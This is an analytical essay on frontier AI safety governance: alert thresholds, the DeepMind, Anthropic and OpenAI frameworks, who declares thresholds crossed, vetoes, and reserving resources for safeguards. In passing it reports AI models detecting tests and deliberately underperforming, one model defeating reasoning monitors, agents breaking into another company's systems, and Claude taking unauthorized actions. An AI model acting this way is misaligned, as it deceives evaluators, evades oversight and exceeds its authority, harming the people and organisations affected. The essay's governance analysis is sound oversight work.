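The rule also supports having an alert threshold below the capability threshold, because inexpensive preparation should start on much weaker evidence than would justify cancelling a launch. If some preliminary security work cost $200,000 and determined whether the company could avoid the $500 million loss, it would be worth doing at a probability of only 0.04%, leaving aside the cost of later steps.

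A real company would know neither p nor L. If the loss in the Friday case could be anything from $50 million to $5 billion, the probability needed to justify a delay could be anything from 10% to 0.1%. If the evaluators could say only that the chance of an attack was between 0.1% and 5%, some of these figures could justify launching and others postponing. The people choosing the figures would also know which ones gave the answer they wanted. And if L includes a catastrophe of almost unlimited size, nearly any probability justifies acting, so the rule no longer helps distinguish one warning from another.

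The rule justifies a safety decision only if L covers the harm to everyone. A company that counted only its own losses, and expected to pay for a twentieth of the damage, would set L at $25 million and launch unless the chance of an attack was above 20%. The rule is more reliable for ranking possible responses by cost, which a company can estimate fairly well, than for deciding whether a particular result is bad enough to stop a launch.

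### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (April 2026) has alert thresholds of roughly this kind. The company's staff run "early warning evaluations" to judge how close a model is to each of its capability thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels. The alert threshold is meant to flag that a model may reach a critical capability level before the next full assessment. Staff can use expert opinion and other information as well as test scores. The framework gives no numerical values for the alert thresholds.

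That definition covers the gap between tests but omits the time needed to decide and to build safeguards. With tests every two months and capability doubling every four, an alert that covered only the gap would trigger at about 71% of the capability threshold, compared with 21% for one that covered the full nine months. Google DeepMind may well allow more time in practice. But its framework says that the company might not determine the specific safeguards until a model reaches the critical level, and safeguards designed at that point will take longer to put in place.

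The current version has no fixed testing interval either. Google DeepMind does a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. It assesses a later version of the model if meaningful new abilities could undermine the earlier case for accepting the risk. The company may test more often, or change the alert thresholds, if progress suggests its safety buffer is too small.

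When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company assesses how close the model is to the critical level, consults experts if necessary and draws up a response plan. Most plans centre on safeguards. If the company decides that the risks are acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may instead include updating the alert threshold. This is reasonable when the threshold was set too low, but it also lets a company raise the threshold after a model has reached it. An independent person should probably have to approve the change in writing.

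Three Gemini models are known to have reached the alert threshold for cyberattack assistance without reaching the critical level. The first was Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. Google DeepMind's response plan was to test more often and speed up its work on safeguards. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' documents, reports in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro also reached the alert threshold. Google DeepMind continued with its safeguards.

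Then in October 2026 the company published its report on Gemini 4 Argon. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, quotes its finding that Google "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" the critical levels for cyberattacks and for biological information. The company said it had added safeguards in response. "Cannot rule out" and "approaching" both stop short of a claim that the model had reached either level, and it is unclear from the wording whether the company treated them as reached. Mowshowitz found the report's table of thresholds sloppy and confusing.

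The first cyber alert seems to have come early enough, about a year and a half before the Argon report. But we can't be sure, because the company revised its framework in between, and its current cyber levels differ from those it used for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A single alert also becomes less informative once several models in a row have set it off. A company in that position would benefit from another alert, set closer to the critical level and requiring a more demanding response.

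Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework added lower levels, called tracked capability levels, for risks of significant but not severe harm. One applies when a model is good enough at understanding its situation and getting around basic oversight that the company cannot rule out that the model could significantly undermine human control. Frontier Risk considers these levels an improvement, but says in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited accountability to outsiders.

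### A threshold that rests on judgement

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how hard it can be to avoid such judgement. The company worries that AI systems could speed up AI research so much that other dangerous capabilities arrive very quickly. Under version 3.4 of its policy, the threshold is met if its models could fully replace its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five). It is also met if AI progress undergoes a "dramatic acceleration" that probably comes from automated research.

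To find a dramatic acceleration, Anthropic must observe or expect progress in overall AI capabilities at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and at twice the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must plausibly account for much of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

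Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one, so if effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough by itself, because progress does not necessarily double when the input does.

Once researchers use AI every day, nobody can observe how fast progress would have been without it. Anthropic clarified the definition in April 2026 and changed it again in July, to address cases where overall progress was steady but would have been much slower without AI. The company decided these would not count, because the trend might continue without accelerating. In its changelog, it admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

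It may also be met late, because a company needs time to see that progress has doubled, although Anthropic's "observe or expect" allows it to act on a forecast. Google DeepMind's lower threshold for AI research has no such provision, and applies when a model "has been used to accelerate AI development" with substantial effect. Such a trigger has some of the weakness of the World Bank's pandemic insurance, which could pay only after the damage had begun. A doubling of progress would also halve the notice given by every other alert threshold that the company had calculated from the old rate.

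There are still good reasons to use judgement. Anthropic stopped relying on prespecified tests in October 2024 because they could miss new risks or trigger far too early, and because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. It began to require an affirmative argument that a model was far enough from the threshold. Judgement can also draw on evidence that no standard test provides. Google DeepMind, for example, considers how much AI is speeding up its own research. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of the whole process, although some parts were becoming automated.

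The people making the judgement usually have a stake in the answer. Mowshowitz argues that holistic assessment works when a company has a strong safety culture but fails completely when the company is only pretending to have one. He thinks the leading developers have made reasonable practical decisions so far, but complains that none of them will commit to anything.

In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold then in force. But it said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on assessments that were more subjective than it would like. It had already partly avoided this problem when it launched Opus 4.5, by promising to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Staff can usually tell whether a new model is clearly more capable than an old one, even if they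 cannot agree on whether it has crossed the threshold.

Other companies could likewise use a measurable alert to start inexpensive work and rely on judgement for more expensive decisions. Anthropic's policy suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with less demanding safeguards, might be sensible.

### What tests could not measure in 2026

Even a measurable alert needs a test that still works at the level where the alert is set. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In May 2026, METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

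Suppose a company's capability threshold were a task that takes a person 160 hours, roughly a month of work. The lead-time rule would put the alert at about 34 hours with a four-month doubling time and 66 hours with a seven-month one. Both are well above the range that METR considered reliable. A result of "at least 16 hours" could not show that the model was still below the alert, so the company would have to treat the alert as met or test the model on harder tasks.

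Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. Mowshowitz reports that Gemini 4 Argon shows this awareness much more than earlier Gemini models. The evidence is mixed on how much it affected the results. Google DeepMind's report has a section on whether the model deliberately underperformed in its biological and chemical tests. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that future systems may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

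For a tripwire, deliberate underperformance is more dangerous than ordinary error because it makes a model look safer than it is. Repeating the test may not help, since the model could fail every attempt on purpose. Testers can look for signs of this in the model's written reasoning. But according to Mowshowitz, Argon can often defeat such monitoring when it has a reason to, though it then does worse on hard tasks.

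Some triggers should therefore not depend on how well the model performs in a test. A company could start preparing when effective compute has grown fourfold since the last thorough assessment, or when six months have passed. It could also act on incidents among its users, which Google DeepMind already monitors. These triggers are crude and will sometimes start unnecessary work, but a model cannot avoid them by doing badly in tests on purpose.

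## Who decides when a threshold is crossed

Any trigger depends on somebody responding to it. When the evaluators in the invented company send their Friday report, there are five jobs to do: run the tests, declare whether the model has crossed the threshold, decide what to do, block that decision if it is bad, and check afterwards that everyone followed the plan. Anthropic and OpenAI both identify who makes the final decision, but Anthropic's policy names no deputy and sets no deadline.

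### Five jobs, and why to separate them

The evaluation team runs the tests and reports what the model did, along with any work the team had no time to finish. Somebody then has to sign the formal finding, in this case "not ruled out". The decision owner weighs the danger against the drawbacks of a delay and chooses the response. Another person or body needs the power to block that choice. Some weeks later, somebody who had no part in the decision compares what people did with what the plan required.

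Suppose the product lead held all five jobs. She has a launch target to meet, so she might end the tests after five attempts, treat the two successes as flukes and approve the release. She could do this without being dishonest, because each judgement has a range of defensible answers and her target would give her a reason to prefer the ones that favour release. Nobody else would be in a position to object, or have any reason to look into it later.

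Giving a job to everybody causes a different problem. On Friday evening, any of the evaluators, security engineers or lawyers could call the chief executive, so each could reasonably assume that someone else already had. The caller also risks being blamed for a false alarm, while the whole company shares the benefit of a timely warning. Relief agencies in Somalia had a similar problem. Each job therefore needs either one named holder or a small body with a chair, as well as a deputy.

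A small company may not have enough suitable people to fill each role separately. It could probably let the evaluation team declare the result, provided it had written down the passing score beforehand. But the person who makes a decision and the person who can veto it have to be different, since a veto over only one's own decisions provides no check.

### Anthropic: two people decide, and two bodies usually hear afterwards

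Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, the company's own experts assess the risks of its models and draft a Risk Report that describes the remaining dangers and whether the benefits justify them. Colleagues look for weaknesses in the draft before it goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee responsible for carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what happens to any plans for development or release.

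After approving a report, they share it and their decisions with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board. So neither the board nor the Trust ordinarily has a veto under the policy.

The board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report if an argument about marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. This is the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little danger, given the danger that other companies' models pose anyway. The extra scrutiny makes sense, because a company can nearly always find a less careful competitor. However, the policy does not specify who judges whether the argument has played a major role, and the obvious candidates are the two people who want approval.

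Anthropic gave the Trust more power in version 3.2, which took effect on 29 April 2026. The Trust can now have all or part of a Risk Report sent for external review, in public or in private, and Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for the reviewers it chooses. Anthropic must also brief the Trust regularly.

A review is compulsory, even if the Trust does not ask for one, when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. The Trust, the board, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can each declare that the omissions are that serious.

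These powers do more to help the Trust discover a bad decision than to help it prevent one. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of submitting it to the board and the Trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. A new model could have been on sale for a month by then. Anthropic intends to work towards finishing external reviews before the board and the Trust consider a report, and may require this later. The Trust also cannot veto changes to the policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose them, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust.

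Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer proposes changes to the rules, interprets them, approves decisions under them and receives reports of violations. The company has partly guarded against the risks of giving one person all these duties. Staff can report violations, anonymously if they choose, to at least one executive who does not answer to the officer, and complaints about the officer's conduct must also be able to reach a board member. At least 200 employees see the full Risk Report. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

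The policy has no arrangement for urgent decisions. It names no deputy for either decision-maker and sets no time limit for a decision. Its time limits are mostly for publishing. Risk Reports come out every three to six months, and Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis after determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones. The policy also has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between the chief executive and the officer. Since the officer's duties include approving relevant deployment decisions, withholding that approval should stop a launch, but it would be better to put this in writing before a dispute arises.

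### OpenAI: advice, decision and oversight

OpenAI separates advice from the decision more clearly. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends what safeguards a model needs. "OpenAI Leadership" can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) introduced the current version in April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published another framework for its legal duties but kept this one as the foundation.

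*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the study of twelve developers by Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, quotes more detail. Leadership makes all final decisions, including whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards, and can make them without the advisory group. The board's committee can demand reports and review decisions, which the board can reverse. As Stelling and colleagues describe it, the advisory group has no veto, and the board may be able to use its own only after leadership has acted.

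The arrangement has changed since OpenAI's first framework in December 2023. MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023) quotes the original rule, under which OpenAI could release a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or below, and could develop it further only if that risk was "high" or below. The board had a veto. According to *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*, the chief executive appointed the advisory group's members for one-year terms, which would have made them somewhat dependent on the person they advised.

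The present rule lets OpenAI release a model with "High" capabilities if its safeguards are sufficient, which leaves more to the judgement of those who assess the safeguards. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that management makes this decision, and that OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable protections.

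On 18 November 2026, OpenAI added an account of how models move from one stage to the next. *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and a model must pass a safety review to advance. These determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, and the board's committee has oversight.

Reviewing each stage is better than reviewing once before launch, because a model can do damage while only the company's own staff are using it, particularly if they have connected it to internal systems. The word "may" is a weakness, though. If the people who made a determination also choose whether to take it to the advisory group, they can keep doubtful cases to themselves, and those cases most need a second opinion. Some discretion is practical, since the group could not look closely at every minor version of every model. OpenAI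 could address both concerns by requiring a group review whenever the evaluators cannot rule out a dangerous capability.

The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that, in the same announcement, OpenAI said it has built a "Control Room" that can stop further output from its research models within 35 seconds of a stop command. This usefully shortens the time needed to carry out a decision, but someone still has to make the decision.

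OpenAI relies on outside organizations as well as its board for checks afterwards. In November 2026 it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR, for example, will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

The assessors' access has limits. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed really able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo's terms, which let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential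 information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. The first assessments concentrate on models and safeguards, and an assessor could do that work well without finding out whether leadership had overruled the advisory group.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind used to be more specific about who reviewed its decisions. Version 2.0 of its framework, from February 2025, named the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council, but joined them with "and/or", so it was unclear which would act. In version 3.0, seven months later, the company replaced all three names with "appropriate governance function", and Stelling and colleagues lowered its score for this. Version 3.1 has a new governance section, which Frontier Risk calls thin.

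Staff who receive a worrying result need to know which committee to call, and outsiders need to know who was supposed to approve a release before they can check whether the right people did. A company may still have good reasons for leaving names out of a public document, since it would have to revise the document whenever a reorganisation changed a committee's title.

The twelve-developer study describes Meta's and xAI's frameworks as they stood in 2025. Meta mentioned a specific leadership team and set out clear criteria for releasing a model. xAI gave few details about who owned which risks, and its rules for deciding whether to proceed were vague. Between February and August 2025, xAI also changed several promises from "would" to "may". For instance, the later version no longer committed xAI to having external teams test its safeguards.

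The table shows who does what. "Blank" marks something Anthropic's policy omits. A dash means only that the published summaries and the 2025 study don't settle the point, so the company may well have an arrangement.

| Job | Named holder | Deputy | Deadline | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | | | | |
| Run the tests | Company experts | Blank | Risk Report every 3–6 months | None |
| Declare the threshold crossed | No separate holder; the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report | Blank | Blank | Board and Trust, if marginal risk plays a major role |
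| Decide the response | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Blank | Blank | As above |
| Block the decision | Board and Trust, in that case only | Blank | Blank | Either can withhold approval |
| Check afterwards | External reviewers in some cases; a yearly procedural review | Blank | Reviewers asked to comment within 30 days | None |
| **OpenAI** | | | | |
| Run the tests | Preparedness team, under the 2023 framework | – | – | – |
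| Declare the threshold crossed | Safety Advisory Group assesses; leadership decides | – | – | Board can reverse |
| Decide the response | Leadership | – | – | Board can reverse |
| Block the decision | Board | – | – | Can reverse a decision |
| Check afterwards | Board committee; four outside assessors on particular questions | – | – | – |
| **Others, deciding the response** | | | | |
| Google DeepMind | "Appropriate governance function" (version 3.0) | – | – | – |
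| Meta | A leadership team (2025 version) | – | – | – |
| xAI | Sparse detail (2025 version) | – | – | – |

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI clearly gives the job of declaring a threshold crossed to someone with no say in the response. OpenAI's advisory group comes close because it assesses the capability level. But it also recommends the safeguards, and leadership can overrule it. At Anthropic, the same two people approve the finding and choose what to do about it, so they may consider the burdens a finding would bring before they decide whether it is true.

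### What the twelve-developer study found

Stelling and colleagues gave each framework a score from 0% to 100% on every criterion, for a total of 780 scores. A framework got 0% if it did not mention a practice, 50% if it addressed it moderately, and 100% if it could hardly be better. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "may consider". One researcher did the initial scoring for governance and another did the rest, then two more checked the scores for consistency.

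Only Microsoft did well on risk ownership, meaning whether a named person answers for a risk. It scored 75% for delegating authority to designated senior executives. Anthropic and NVIDIA scored 50%, and the other nine scored 25% or less, with seven of them at 10% or below.

Four companies scored 50%, the highest score any company received, on having a clear policy to pause development when safeguards fall short. OpenAI promised to halt development at its "Critical" level but did not cover withdrawing a model already in use. Anthropic promised to pause training of more capable models but used weaker language about deployment. Meta's promise applied only if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so it might not apply if a rival's model was equally dangerous. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system".

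| Company | Rules for proceeding | Executive risk officer | Challenge to management | Board risk oversight | Policy to halt development |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 75% | 75% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| OpenAI | 75% | 0% | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Google DeepMind | 50% or more | 0% | 10% or less | 10% or less | 25% or less |
| Meta | 75% | 0% | 25% | 10% or less | 50% |
| xAI | 10% | 0% | 10% or less | 10% or less | 50% |

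These marks are for written policies, so a company with good practices and a short policy would do badly. The study also gave credit for describing a process, whether or not the process was any good. The marks are also dated. Anthropic's are for version 2.2 of its policy, which it has since rewritten, dropping the promise to pause regardless of what its competitors do. SaferAI disclosed that it helped write the framework of G42, which came third overall.

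Perhaps the most useful result is that a company adopting the best governance practices found across the twelve frameworks would score 75% for governance, while the median was 20%. This was the widest gap among the four areas studied. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from banking or aviation, whereas nobody yet knows how to measure some AI risks. The immaturity of the science is therefore a poor excuse for not having named a risk owner.

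### Chief executive or independent officer

There are good reasons to let the chief executive decide. When a warning comes, someone may have to postpone a launch, move engineers to other work and disappoint a large customer. A chief executive can do all of this without calling a meeting. A safety officer without staff or computing power could do very little of it, and may know only what the evaluators found, while the chief executive also hears about security incidents, contracts and competitors. It is also clear who is responsible if the chief executive's decision turns out badly.

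The case against letting chief executives decide is mainly about commercial interest. They answer to investors, who see the cost of a delay immediately, while the harm it prevents might never have happened anyway. California makes this kind of accusation in its lawsuit against OpenAI, ITPro reports. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". He cites 80 incidents, including one in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. This is one side's claim, and even if true, it would not prove that an independent officer would have done better.

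Chief executives also have less of an information advantage than it seems, because test results usually reach them through several managers, some of whom want the launch to go ahead. Their accountability is limited too, because it depends on somebody being able and willing to enforce it.

A truly independent officer would avoid some of these problems, but one whose job or budget the chief executive controls will find it hard to refuse the chief executive more than once. Anthropic's policy describes its officer as "a designated member of staff" and does not specify who can remove that person. Stelling and colleagues could not tell from the earlier version whether the officer was meant to make decisions or to challenge them. Banks usually separate these roles because people rarely challenge their own decisions very hard.

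Giving the board the final say has drawbacks, because boards meet rarely and depend on management for information. A board can also find it difficult to use its formal powers against a chief executive. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and he was back in charge five days later. Whatever the merits of that dismissal, a director thinking of overruling a chief executive about a launch would probably remember it.

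On balance, the chief executive seems the right person to decide the response, mainly because a chief executive can act quickly and has authority over resources. But someone else should declare whether the model has crossed the threshold. The chief executive should also need another person's agreement to release a model after a bad finding, though one person's decision should be enough to stop.

### One owner or a committee, advice or a veto

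Several companies in the study favour having a group decide. G42 has a Frontier AI Governance Board made up of its Chief Responsible AI Officer, Head of Responsible AI, Head of Technology Risk and General Counsel. At Naver, the board or its risk management committee makes the final decision. Cohere's chief executive instead delegates authority over risk to one person, the chief scientist.

A committee has more knowledge than a single decision-maker and is harder for one person to pressure. But it has to meet before it can decide, and its members can blame each other for a poor decision. Having a committee advise and one person decide keeps much of the benefit. This is roughly OpenAI's design, except that the decision rests with "leadership", which is more than one person.

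Whether the advisers should also have a veto depends on how many dangerous launches the company can tolerate missing and how many harmless ones it can tolerate blocking. Suppose three reviewers judge independently, and each has a 70% chance of recognising a dangerous launch and a 10% chance of objecting to a harmless one.

| Rule for blocking a launch | Dangerous launches blocked | Harmless launches blocked |
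|---|---|---|
| A single reviewer decides | 70% | 10% |
| Any one of the three can block | 97% | 27% |
| Two of the three must agree | 78% | 3% |
| All three must agree | 34% | 0.1% |

In the earlier Friday case, a delay costs $5 million, an attack costs $500 million, and 3% of such launches would lead to an attack. Across 100 launches, letting any one reviewer block would cost about $187 million in delays and attacks. Requiring two to agree would cost about $349 million, because more dangerous launches would get through. If an attack cost only $50 million, requiring two would be cheaper, at about $58 million compared with $150 million for individual vetoes. Individual vetoes therefore suit decisions where the possible harm is very large compared with the cost of waiting.

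The 97% is too optimistic for a real company. All three reviewers would probably read the same report from the same evaluators, so if the tests missed a dangerous ability, all three would miss it too. Each might also read less carefully, knowing that two others were reading the report. Two vetoes held by people with different sources of information could easily give more protection than five held by colleagues in one department.

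An adviser can express a doubt with much less conflict than a veto would cause, an advantage the arithmetic leaves out. In most organisations, using a veto is a hostile act, and a person who has to work with the product team next week may never judge a problem serious enough to justify it. If advisers have no veto, a decision owner who rejects their recommendation should at least have to explain why in writing and send a copy to the board before the launch.

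### Filling the five jobs for Friday

The invented company could put the head of evaluations in charge of the tests and have a safety officer, whom only a board committee can appoint or dismiss, declare whether a threshold has been crossed. The chief executive would decide the response, or the head of security would if the chief executive couldn't be reached. After a finding of "not ruled out", both the safety officer and the chair of the board committee would have to agree to a release. An outside reviewer would examine the records a few weeks later.

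At four on Friday the chief executive is on a plane, so the decision passes to the head of security. He can postpone Tuesday's launch on his own authority, but neither he nor the chief executive, who lands on Saturday, can approve it alone. The veto applies only to decisions to release, so nobody could use it to force a launch the decision owner wanted to stop.

The product lead could reasonably complain that two people who don't have to meet her targets could now delay her launch, and that an over-cautious safety officer might do so repeatedly. The company could require the officer to give reasons in writing and let the full board committee overrule the officer's decision. It would also have to accept that some of the launches the officer stopped would have done no harm.

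## Reserving money, staff and computing power

The head of security can postpone Tuesday's launch, but the engineers and computing power he needs next are still committed to other work. He can get them quickly only if the company has decided in advance whose work will stop.

### What a warning costs

Building safeguards can take longer than anything else. In October 2024 Anthropic published a list of the safeguards it planned for AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, the protections it uses for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. The company needed classifiers, which are models that screen requests and answers in real time. It also needed slower checks afterwards, a way to vet customers with good reason to want fewer restrictions, and a procedure for repairing the safeguards whenever somebody got past them. Protecting the model weights required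 many more measures, from multi-person approval for access to sweeps of the offices for listening devices. Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, seven months after publishing the list, and had started the work before publishing it.

More testing also takes time and may not settle the question. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out how much its models increased biological risk, but the results were ambiguous. More powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

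Monitoring costs money for as long as people use the model. A second model usually has to read what the first one does, so the computing bill grows with usage. To limit that bill under Anthropic's 2024 plan, a small, cheap model would scan everything and pass only suspicious material to a more capable one.

People also have to respond to what the monitors find. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI has introduced tools that alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and pause the model automatically if nobody resolves the alert in that time. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, which is more than four full-time jobs even without allowing for holidays. A shortage of reviewers can make good monitoring much less useful. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment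 and security efforts* (2026) describes how, in spring 2026, automated checks were finding flaws in the company's training environments (the practice tasks from which a model learns by trial and error) faster than staff could judge or fix them.

Chips kept free for an emergency earn nothing while idle. A delayed launch also loses revenue, and perhaps customers who go to a competitor. Setting aside money for engineers doesn't protect a company's lead during the delay. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called a six-week delay substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

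### Paying before the trigger and after it

The company has to spend some of this money beforehand, whether or not a warning comes, on developing classifiers, training engineers in security work and negotiating contracts. The rest, like the money the UN approved in advance for Bangladesh, stays unspent until the trigger is met, then pays for extra tests, transferred staff and added monitoring.

A developer with a large emergency fund and no preparation would still be slow to respond, because it couldn't complete seven months of work at once, however much it spent. Anthropic avoided this delay by starting on its ASL-3 protections early. Claude Sonnet 3.7, its newest model in early 2025, did not require them, but the company expected that a model coming soon might. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) accompanied the release of the next model, Claude Opus 4.

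Paying for safeguards early may also make it easier to admit that a model has crossed a threshold. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, one justification for Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy was that the old rules gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because doing so would have brought very costly safeguards or even a pause. A company that has already built the safeguards has less to lose from an honest finding, although it may still lose revenue.

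### Four ways to reserve resources

| Reserve | What it guards against | How a company can empty it |
|---|---|---|
| A ring-fenced budget | Arguing over who pays after a warning | Charging ordinary work to it, or cutting it at the next budget round |
| A standing share of computing power | Product and research teams taking every chip | Leaving the share undefined, or promising most of it for later years |
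| Staff with an agreed transfer order | Managers refusing to release people | Exempting the best engineers, or calling them back early |
| Contracts with outside testers | Waiting for a tester, or relying only on the company's own view | Restricting access, or suspending outside tests |

A budget is the easiest of these to set up but probably the least useful alone, since a company can't quickly hire an engineer who already knows its systems. The budget needs an owner outside the product team and a written list of what it may pay for. Money given to another organisation is harder to take back. For example, OpenAI granted $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund for independent research created by the UK AI Security Institute. That money supports research, and OpenAI couldn't use it to respond to a warning.

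Until the reserved chips are needed, the company could let researchers use them for jobs that save their progress regularly, on the condition that the researchers give them up within an hour of a trigger. The researchers may come to depend on the chips, and then each interruption may seem too disruptive to allow. Occasional drills would show whether the company can get the chips back.

A transfer order names the people who move, the work they leave and who covers for them. It should also state what they must finish before they return, because their old managers will ask for them back as soon as the immediate alarm has passed. The names go out of date whenever somebody resigns or changes jobs, so someone has to check them about once a month.

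Outside testers can help in an emergency only if they and the developer have already agreed on a price, a notice period and access to the model. They may also need time to prepare safely. After its models reached real computer systems during tests in 2026, Anthropic suspended outside cyber tests of pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards while it worked out new rules. It then asked testers to begin by having the model try to escape from the test environment under close supervision, before the real test. A developer that relied only on outside testers would have had no such tests during the suspension.

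Retainers keep a tester available, but they create their own conflict of interest by making the tester dependent on the company's money. For formal reviews of its risk reports, Anthropic says it will avoid teams whose revenue and success depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. Companies may also give testers less access than they promised. Mowshowitz argues that this is partly because companies have intellectual property to protect.

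### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI made the best-known promise to reserve computing power for safety. It was starting a Superalignment team, led by its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years" to this problem.

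Less than a year later, Kahn (2024) reported in the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that OpenAI had never kept this promise. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told him that its total allocation had been far below 20%. The team received its computing power through the company's ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra chips between budget meetings, but executives routinely turned the team down. According to these sources, Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and others, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions.

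The team published research in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but a source said the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas. In May 2024, Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people and moved the remaining members to other work.

OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, had already replied publicly to Leike, who wrote after resigning that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". They thanked him and said OpenAI needed to keep improving its safety work. The parts of their reply that Kahn quotes are about testing and security and do not address the 20%.

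The promise left several things open:

- It didn't say how the 20% would be spread over time. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first and most of the rest in the fourth year.
- It set aside computing power for a problem, not for one team. OpenAI called Superalignment its main research bet but expected many other teams to contribute, so it could have counted their work too.
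- It covered only what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's computing power later grew tenfold, 20% of the old amount would be 2% of the new.
- It named nobody who could release the chips over an executive's objection, and it promised no public accounting.

Suppose OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips. In its first year, the team could have expected 20,000 under the most generous reading of the commitment, 5,000 if the company divided the total evenly, and 1,000 if the company held most of the total back until the end. The team lasted only about ten months, so it might have received almost nothing even if OpenAI had been following the last reading.

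Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some feared losing their jobs or shares. But they agreed that the team got far less than 20%, and Leike's public complaint supports their account of a shortage. They disagreed about the cause. Most said the problem got worse after the failed attempt to dismiss Altman in November 2023, when Sutskever lost his influence, while one said it had existed from the start. A reserve is unreliable if the team needs a powerful ally in the company to get it.

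OpenAI could have avoided most of the ambiguity by promising a specific number of chip-hours each quarter (a chip-hour is one chip running for an hour) and naming an official outside the research budget who was required to release them.

### What the companies mobilised in 2026

Anthropic moved far more people in 2026, though it apparently had not reserved them. In early April its security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences, which took priority where necessary over other work, including research. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict conditions before returning to its old work, and Anthropic says most had done so by early summer.

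Press reports differ on when the transfer started. Nolan gives April, as Anthropic does, but Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* lists it among the changes made after the incidents disclosed in July, and ITPro described it in September as something the company was just then doing. April is more convincing, because most of the teams could hardly have finished by early summer if they had started in August.

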